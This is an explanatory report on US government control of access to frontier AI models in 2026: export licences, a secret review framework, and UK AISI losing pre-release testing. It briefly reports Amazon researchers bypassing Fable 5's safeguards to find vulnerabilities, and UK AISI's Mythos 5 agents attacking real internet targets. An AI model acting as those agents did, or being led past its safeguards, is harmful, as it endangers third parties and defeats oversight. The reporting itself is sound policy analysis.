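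| Date | Newest model | Model 3 months older | Model 6 months older | Gap at 3 months | Gap at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 (a guess) | 1.5 (a guess) | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 | 189 |

Nardo says this gap might grow from 2 times to 60 times. The 60 isn't in the table, but a lag of four and a half months would give about that figure in May 2029. Nardo concludes that equal access might be worth more than a tenfold increase in staff at outside organisations.

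A commenter who agreed with the essay expected most safety work to happen outside the leading company when it matters most, partly because people at trailing developers will also be outsiders. Even the leading company's own safety staff could lose access if it restricted its best model to a small group. The commenter considered access for studying models about as important as access for using them.

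### Do the figures hold up?

These figures depend heavily on the forecast that progress will keep accelerating. If uplift grew by the same factor every quarter, a fixed lag would always leave outsiders behind by the same factor. In the forecast, uplift rises about 2.7 times between August and November 2028, then 9 times in the next quarter and 20 times in the one after. At a steady 2.7 times per quarter, the gap would stay at 2.7 times for a three-month lag and about 7 times for a six-month lag. Those gaps would still be a serious disadvantage, but far smaller than 189 times.

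The three-month lag itself is believable. Two months passed between the limited release of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5, and Anthropic's own staff must have had the Preview earlier still. Nardo also thought it plausible that this would be the last generation almost anyone could buy, but put the chance of that at perhaps 10% when a commenter asked how developers would keep their revenue growing. Anthropic has since put Fable 5.1 on general sale, so that hasn't happened yet.

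A bigger problem is that the table measures software research, while many of Nardo's outsiders do other work. Nardo admits that the table therefore probably overstates the gap. Suppose AI can speed up only half of a researcher's work, while the rest, such as interviews or waiting for an experiment to finish, takes as long as before. An uplift of 84 on that half makes the researcher 1.98 times as fast overall, and an uplift of 9 makes them 1.8 times as fast, so the ninefold gap shrinks to 10%. If AI can speed up 90% of the work, the researcher is about 9 times as fast with the higher uplift and 5 times as fast with the lower one, a 1.8-fold gap.

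The calculation may be too reassuring, because it assumes that both models can help with the same share of the work. A much better model could probably do tasks that the older one couldn't. But the calculation does show that Nardo's headline figure applies only to work that AI can do almost entirely.

Nardo ranked safeguards third and guessed that they wouldn't contribute much to the gap. Nardo's reasons were that external safety researchers hadn't complained about refusals, that developers' staff might face safeguards too, and that identity checks could solve the problem if it arose. The Redwood researcher's reply contradicted the claim about complaints. Identity checks have since allowed cyber and biology work, as Nardo expected, but not AI development. But Nardo also said safeguards could become one of the biggest bottlenecks within 6 to 12 months.

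Safeguards may deserve a higher rank, because falling back to an older model has much the same effect as delaying the new one's release. When Anthropic sends a question about training models to Opus 4.8, the researcher gets the older model's help, however early the newer one went on sale. These fallbacks affect work on AI development, the field where insiders pull furthest ahead in the forecast.

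## What approval does the United States government now require?

The United States government does not formally require approval before a developer releases an AI model. Congress has passed no law requiring it, and the executive order that set up a government review describes the review as voluntary. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreigners use two of its models without a licence. That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models, and OpenAI agreed. A developer that released a very capable model now without the government's agreement would be taking a serious risk.

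Only some of these official acts were legally binding, and the public can read only some of them.

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | Binding on the developer? | Text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump ordered agencies to set up a review of new models | No | Yes |
| 12 June | Commerce required licences for foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes, through Bloomberg |
| By 25 June | The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Apparently not | No |
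| 26 June | Commerce exempted listed organisations from the Mythos 5 licence | Loosened the order of 12 June | Press quotations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models | Ended the order of 12 June | Press quotations |
| August | The White House finished its framework for reviews | Described as voluntary | No |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about defending computer networks. Section 3, which is about new AI models, gave a group of agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework.

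The benchmark is a classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models pass the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count under the order, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen wouldn't be covered unless it also passed the cyber threshold.

The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together.

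The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before public release. A developer that wanted its partners to start on 1 October would give the government access from 1 September at the earliest. General release could come weeks after 1 October, because the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the window as up to 30 days before release, which leaves out the partner stage.

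The order has no provision for what happens if the government finds a problem. The agencies get access to the model, but no power to reject it or extend the review. The order also doesn't specify whether they get a version without safeguards. The stated purposes of partner access are to promote secure innovation and to protect critical infrastructure. Safety research might fit under the first, but Trump didn't mention it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that agencies have to pay for the work the order requires from their existing budgets.

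The last clause of Section 3 rules out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies can't cite Section 3 as their authority for a licence, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them, which Section 5 of the order explicitly preserves. Section 5 also prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order, including an organisation that the government left off a partner list.

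In May, Trump abandoned an earlier draft of the order that gave the government 90 days for its review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order gave the government 30 days for a voluntary review. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different law.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

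Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June, three days after it launched the two models. The letter, as quoted by News Times (2026), required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under US export rules, a foreign person is an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the United States. A British engineer in San Francisco could therefore still use Fable 5 with a green card, but not on a work visa without a licence. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's own staff.

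Americans could still use both models under the letter, but Anthropic turned them off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

Some commentary confuses Claude Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), for example, discusses the April announcement and the June export controls on "Mythos" as if they concerned the same model. The letter named only Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic said access to all its other models would continue.

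The dispute began with a report by Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on the day of the letter, according to PBS.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export order was a reluctant last resort. He also said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

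Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) doesn't mention any earlier request to withdraw the model. The company says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which was used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argues that recalling a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

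Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from other developers. If those tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it says CAISI researchers tested Fable's safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

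In the weeks before Fable's release, US officials, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack the model's safeguards. Cooperating with government testers didn't protect Anthropic from an order three days after the release.

### The terms of the return

Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes a passage that extends the exemption to those organisations' foreign employees. The list reportedly had around 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and Anthropic described them as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure.

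Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) includes parts of that letter. In them, Lutnick refers to "Covered Models", presumably the two models in his first letter. Trump's order uses a similar term, "covered frontier model", but whether a model qualifies depends on an NSA decision, and nobody has published one for either model.

On 30 June Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick's letter listed what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

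- look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for future releases
- report any malicious activity it finds

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with the added cyber classifier described earlier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flags coding requests that are harmless more often.

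Anthropic has separately committed to giving chosen government partners earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners can test both before a broad release. It will also provide staff to work with the government's testers, set aside computing power for them, and notify officials about significant jailbreaks.

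Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. By then, however, neither model needed an export licence. Some of the restriction was Anthropic's own choice, since it had never offered Mythos 5 to the public. But the government's role in deciding who else could have it apparently rested on Anthropic's agreement to cooperate rather than on any order still in force. An organisation that couldn't get Mythos 5 in July would therefore have had no licence decision to appeal.

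### The preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the administration wanted a limited release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees in a memo that the government would approve access customer by customer. He added that OpenAI had told officials this was "not our preferred long term model".

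OpenAI launched the preview the next day. Its public notice, which the Center for American Progress quotes, was vaguer than the memo. OpenAI wrote that at the government's request it was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This leaves unclear whether officials had to approve each partner or could reject any of them. But Semafor also reported that the White House had asked for a release to government-approved users, which fits the memo better.

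OpenAI's executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House was approving customers, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The company planned to add more customers the following week, including some international partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about 12 days.

OpenAI probably agreed partly because it feared similar treatment to Anthropic, which had just lost two models. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic, so it might have accepted some limits anyway.

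No legal basis for the request is known, and a request doesn't need one. Neither OpenAI nor the customers who had to wait had anything to challenge in court.

### Does the government choose who gets access?

CNBC reported in July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the United States government now requires its approval for access to frontier AI models. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, the government would have to explicitly approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, according to a summary in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

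A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

The official's denial was about releases, while CNBC's sources were talking about recipients. Both could be right, because the government could select who receives a model early without formally approving its release. Commerce clearly selected the recipients of Mythos 5, since Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted only the organisations in its annex. The evidence that the government selected recipients for GPT-5.6 comes from Altman's memo and press reports. The claim that every partner list now needs approval comes from CNBC's two unnamed sources.

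Both companies' June launches came before the framework existed, so officials made these decisions without the procedure Trump had told them to design. In July, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the government had published none of its procedures, standards or definitions.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline, and held staff-level meetings with companies about it the next day. Three sources told Axios that the White House would not release the document and would give details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

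Trump's order requires the benchmark to be classified but not the framework, so keeping the framework private was the White House's choice.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the August meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. This definition is narrower than the order's because it excludes open models, but it may also be broader, because "national security risks" could include biology and the order mentions only cyber capabilities.

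During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees' access would be limited. Axios doesn't specify whether these are the government's employees or the developer's. If they are the developer's, reviews would also slow down insiders, which would slightly narrow the gap in access that worries Nardo.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible. Test results from a nearly finished model are more likely to apply to the version customers get, but the developer has less time to fix any problems the government finds. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in each review, with no single office in charge.

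Even participating companies may not have the framework's text. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies had commented on a draft but were now essentially relying on memory. Semafor had reported on 4 August that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details before that day's meeting. The accounts fit together most easily if the companies first saw a draft at the meeting or later. The September report also said that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

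Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published. A small company building its first very capable model would have to decide whether to join a process whose rules its larger competitors have already discussed with the government.

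The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It is unclear whether the White House published the framework between then and December.

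### Was the June order lawful?

The order of 12 June was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allows this, and the main question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export rules. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without a public rulemaking. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

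The rules also apply when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights would probably qualify. But Fable's users never receive the weights, only the model's answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating access to the model as a release of it would be a considerable stretch. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not already cover it.

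The government could answer that access lets foreign companies copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers do this. The essay compares this to ordinary software. A determined engineer can reconstruct some of a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules exclude that version from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make handing over software an export, it is hard to see why it would make providing a model's answers one.

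Another possible argument is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. If Fable wrote an exploit for a foreign user, the exploit might be information that the rules already cover. But that would justify controls only on particular answers, and Lutnick's letter covered the whole model, including its help with everyday tasks. Rozenshtein thinks that justifying a total ban would also require showing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

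The provisions that Commerce cited are more problematic. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick used it to restrict people from every country and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses he meant. He also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. On 18 June, members of Congress sent a letter asking whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that this power requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

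Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", while the Harvard essay describes it as novel and uncertain. They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which provisions Commerce was using. The essay's judgement is better informed, although no court has endorsed it.

Other laws don't fit well either. The Commerce Department might have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the entry for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that its Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the emergency law behind such sanctions exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

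The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. If the court decides that lifting them ended the dispute, the question will remain open until the next such letter.

### The security case for review

A review before release makes sense if a model is much better than existing tools at finding software flaws. Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. If such a model goes on general sale immediately, attackers get it at the same time as the hospitals and banks that need to fix their software. Fixing a flaw on every affected system usually takes longer than exploiting it on one, so even a few weeks' head start for defenders could prevent serious damage.

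The government is also well placed to arrange that head start. It knows about some threats that developers don't, and Trump's order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. A developer eager to launch shouldn't be the only judge of whether its safeguards are good enough.

It is reasonable for the NSA to keep its cyber tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or not, and hostile states would learn what the agency considers dangerous. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish who makes the decisions, how long they take and how a developer can contest one.

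The Congressional Research Service warns that the time allowed for reviews might be too short, that major developers could decline to join, and that collecting sensitive model details in government systems would make those systems a target. The exclusion of open models also limits how much time a review can give defenders. UK AISI found that open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed models on cyber tasks, so defenders may have only months before anyone can download a similar model.

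Many critics of the June order accept that the government should review models. Anthropic said in its protest that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials use blunt tools such as emergency export controls because they have no standard way to evaluate a model and no proportionate remedies. On this view, the June shutdown is a reason to build a better review process.

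### Is this "de facto licensing"?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The administration now sets the standards that models must meet and decides who gets them early and when developers can release them. The author, Adam Conner, also wrote the October article about the framework's open questions, so the two are not independent opinions, but others have reached similar conclusions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order the worst version of a licensing regime, because it came after the release and followed no agreed threshold. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, predicted that participation would become close to mandatory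 in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

The administration says that the order forbids licensing and that participation is voluntary. Just Security argues that a mandatory system would have needed either an existing legal power, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress. Without one of these, it argues, courts would quickly stop such a system. This is a good argument about what the order permits, but it is less reassuring about what officials can do, since they restricted one company under a different law and another through a request.

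"Licensing" is the correct word for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 between 12 and 30 June, because Lutnick's letter required a licence. "Approval" is more accurate for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for officials to agree but apparently had no legal duty to wait. For models released since August, the right word depends on a document that isn't public and on what would happen to a developer that refused to take part.

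The only known evidence about what happens when a developer refuses a government request comes from Sacks. If his account is right, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and the order followed when Anthropic refused. Any developer that receives a similar request will remember that. But another company might have had more room to refuse, because Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

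A licensing law would normally set out criteria that apply to everyone, and a company could argue in court that officials had ignored them. Without published criteria, an outsider can't tell whether the government restricted Anthropic's model because it was dangerous or because of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, warned when Trump signed the order that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

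Some of Trump's allies were also uneasy. Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but by 29 June he was warning that limits on access to America's best models could undercut Trump's own strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). These positions are consistent if he saw the Anthropic order as an emergency measure for one flawed release and the request to OpenAI as the start of a routine.

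## How has government approval changed who can test a model, and when?

The US government now influences which outsiders can test the most capable American models, and it wants its own agencies to test them first. The clearest effect so far has been on Britain. In September 2026 Anthropic launched a model without giving UK AISI access beforehand, apparently for the first time. The White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them, then dropped the request in October. No private evaluator is known to have lost access for this reason, but evaluators disclose so little about their access that such a loss could easily go unnoticed.

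### Who decides, and who goes first

For some models, an outsider now needs the agreement of US officials as well as the developer. This is documented for OpenAI's customers, who had to wait for GPT-5.6 in June after the government asked OpenAI to restrict the model before its release. It was the first time the government had asked this of an American AI company. Axios reported that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

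Officials had already objected to a developer's choice of partners. In the spring, Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations and planned to add 70 more. The White House opposed the plan, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power, according to *us to evaluate upcoming models*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, so the objection delayed the expansion at most. It isn't clear whether officials changed their minds or Anthropic went ahead without their agreement.

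In July an administration official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. That may be legally true, but a developer can still decide that ignoring officials isn't worth the trouble.

Except in Britain's case, the claim that government approval affects evaluators as well as customers is an inference. Nobody has published an example of officials rejecting a particular private evaluator. An evaluator that doesn't get a model may not know whether the developer or the government is responsible, because the developer could be waiting for officials or using them as an excuse.

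The government has also gained earlier access to models. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, agreements from May 2026 let CAISI evaluate models before they are publicly available. Early access does not necessarily mean the government tests a model before other testers do. In 2024, for example, the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 jointly.

Trump's June order went further by letting the US government have a model before trusted partners do, at least when the developer has joined the voluntary framework. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls this an exclusive preview. It is less certain whether private evaluators also have to wait. A developer could argue that METR is helping with the developer's own safety assessment and so isn't a "partner", but the framework is unpublished, so it is unclear whether it allows this.

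### Nationality and critical infrastructure

On 12 June, the Commerce Department made nationality a condition of access by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreigners. The order lasted until 30 June, but Anthropic later limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to American organisations.

These two conditions would affect an evaluator differently. A British researcher working at METR on a visa would have needed a licence to use Fable 5 under the June order. The same researcher could presumably use Mythos 5.1 if METR were one of the chosen organisations, because that limit applies to the employer. UK AISI would meet neither condition, yet it was running Mythos 5 in late July, so officials or Anthropic must have been willing to make exceptions.

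Some organisations got access because of their value to critical infrastructure. Anthropic used this criterion for Project Glasswing before the government became involved, and it says the organisations that Commerce exempted from the Mythos 5 licence in June were operators and defenders of such infrastructure. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that Joe Levy, chief executive of the security firm Sophos, and many of his colleagues signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift the restrictions on the model.

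We can fairly safely infer that evaluators such as METR would rank near the bottom of any list based on the damage an attack could do, since an attack on them wouldn't cut off anyone's water or electricity. Evaluators are useful because of what they can find out about a model, and selecting them for that would require a separate category. The government may have created one, but there is no public sign of it.

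Outside researchers can't easily prepare for such conditions because they keep changing. Soon after Nardo concluded that infrastructure mattered more than security, nationality seemed to matter most. In the July discussion of Nardo's essay, someone whose team was negotiating for computing power asked whether a European data centre was riskier than an American one, and whether to pay for a security certificate. Nardo leaned towards dealing with obstacles as they arose, since a group could spend a year meeting a condition that by then no longer applied.

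### A hypothetical calendar

Suppose a developer gives the government a finished model on day 0, a Monday. Trusted partners get it on day 30, and the public gets it on day 44. An outside evaluator needs 20 business days, or four weeks, to test it thoroughly.

| When the evaluator gets the model | Business days before release | When 20 business days are up |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, alongside the government | 32 | Day 28, 16 days before release |
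| Day 30, as a trusted partner | 10 | Day 58, two weeks after release |
| Day 44, with the public | 0 | Day 72, four weeks after release |

Only the first evaluator can finish in time. It would even have results before the trusted partners got the model, so the developer could fix a serious problem before the model reached anyone outside the government. But the order does not provide for a private evaluator to start on day 0.

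The trusted partner gets half the time it needs, and part of that goes to the developer, which has to read the findings and decide what to do about them. If that takes a week, the partner has only five business days for testing. The third evaluator also loses time, and it gets only the version with safeguards.

Still, 10 business days isn't short by recent standards. METR had the same amount of time with Claude Opus 5.5. UK AISI had only three working days with Opus 4.6, months before the order, so developers were already giving evaluators too little time.

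How much testing time an evaluator loses to the review depends on when the developer would otherwise have launched. If the developer had planned to launch on day 14, the evaluator would have had 10 business days anyway, and the review only delays them by a month. If it had planned to launch on day 44, the evaluator could have had 32 business days and loses 22 of them.

The developer could give the trusted partner a full 20 business days by waiting until day 58 to launch. The government could allow the same 20 days by finishing its review on day 16, since the order sets 30 days as a maximum.

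These figures also assume that the model doesn't change after day 0. Officials have encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form, which helps. But if the government's testers find a flaw and the developer retrains the model, an evaluator who started on day 0 may have to repeat some work. The trusted partner would be more likely to get the final version.

### UK AISI and Claude Mythos 5.1

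UK AISI had excellent access until September. In June a minister told the House of Lords that very few other organisations had been able to use Mythos and Fable before launch (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Around the start of August, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sandle, a Reuters reporter, that the institute had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model.

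Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that similar organisations in the United States did get access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, adds that the decision worried the British government and the institute.

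British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports a related fear that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

Anthropic didn't explain the decision to the press, but its launch announcement gave a partial reason. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. This suggests that the government had some influence over who could access Mythos 5.1, but it doesn't show whether officials demanded the limit or Anthropic chose it to avoid another dispute.

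In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express. He stressed that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes him as saying that the institute's relationships with developers let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". That is a weaker claim than Narayan's "almost every" model a month earlier.

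UK AISI's accident in July, when its Mythos 5 agents attacked real targets on the internet, might have made Anthropic more cautious. But it can't fully explain the limit, because the limit applied to every organisation outside the United States.

### The White House's request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices behind the GPT-5.6 request. The official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before American partners got the models.

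A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. So people from both governments have supported the story, but they all did so anonymously, and the text of the request isn't public.

The report was awkward for Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week arguing that UK AISI should play a leading role in AI safety. His government played down the news and said the institute was still working closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic.

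The request meant the companies had to either withhold their models from UK AISI or risk displeasing Trump's White House, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's story. Neither company was legally required to give UK AISI anything, so withholding a model was the safer choice.

Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, citing Mythos 5.1. This is plausible, but the press reports don't give the date of the White House's request, so it may have come after 1 September. The request as described also covered only the period before US agencies had tested a model. Some US organisations were already using Mythos 5.1. If the agencies had finished testing it by then, the request alone wouldn't explain why Anthropic kept it from Britain.

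It is also unclear which other models UK AISI missed. Mythos 5.1 is the only one it has confirmed it didn't get. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's report. But the other reports mention only "new" models, and The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

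Losing access to Opus 5.5 before release would have mattered less to UK AISI than losing access to Mythos 5.1. When a model is on general sale, the institute can still use the public version, and misses only the early access and the version with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 never went on general sale, so the institute had no version of it to test.

### Was this the policy for "every new frontier model"?

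The senior official told Politico that the request was not new. The official said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

UK AISI's record makes this hard to accept at face value.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did UK AISI test it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Apparently, since Anthropic's system card includes its findings |
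| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unconfirmed, but reportedly not |

A complete ban on British testing before release can't have applied to every new model. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the institute's involvement. Astra is the most important case because it was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability, so a policy meant to secure US systems first should have applied to it.

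The official may have meant only that US agencies go first. In that case, they could have finished reviewing Astra before UK AISI got it, and UK AISI could still have tested it before the launch. Nobody has published the dates of the US review, so this reading can't be checked.

Even so, "every" was probably an exaggeration. The White House finished its framework only in August, two months after UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If the companies had already been following the same rule, they would probably not have needed a new request in September. The simplest explanation is that officials had only recently adopted the policy, or begun to apply it to Britain, and that the official made it sound older. This would also explain why OpenAI gave UK AISI early access to Astra a few weeks before the White House was asking both companies to withhold models.

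### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, and that American developers could again give models to UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

The next day Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list the others. This isn't much evidence of a reversal, because reports of the request had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google may have been free to share Argon throughout. Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

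In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the United States restored access after 17 days. That figure is the time between the two press reports, and the restriction probably lasted longer. By 11 October UK AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days, and nobody has announced that it received the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

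The best evidence that access recovered is UK AISI's Zero Energy results, published on 1 December. They covered a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. According to TRT Haber, the model had gone on sale only about two weeks earlier. UK AISI may have run some of the tests after the launch, but OpenAI was clearly willing to share a powerful new model. It is unclear whether Anthropic has done the same with Mythos 5.2.

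On 24 October the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for staff and computing power, but it can't guarantee access to American models. UK AISI was already the world's best-funded government AI institute when it missed out on Mythos 5.1.

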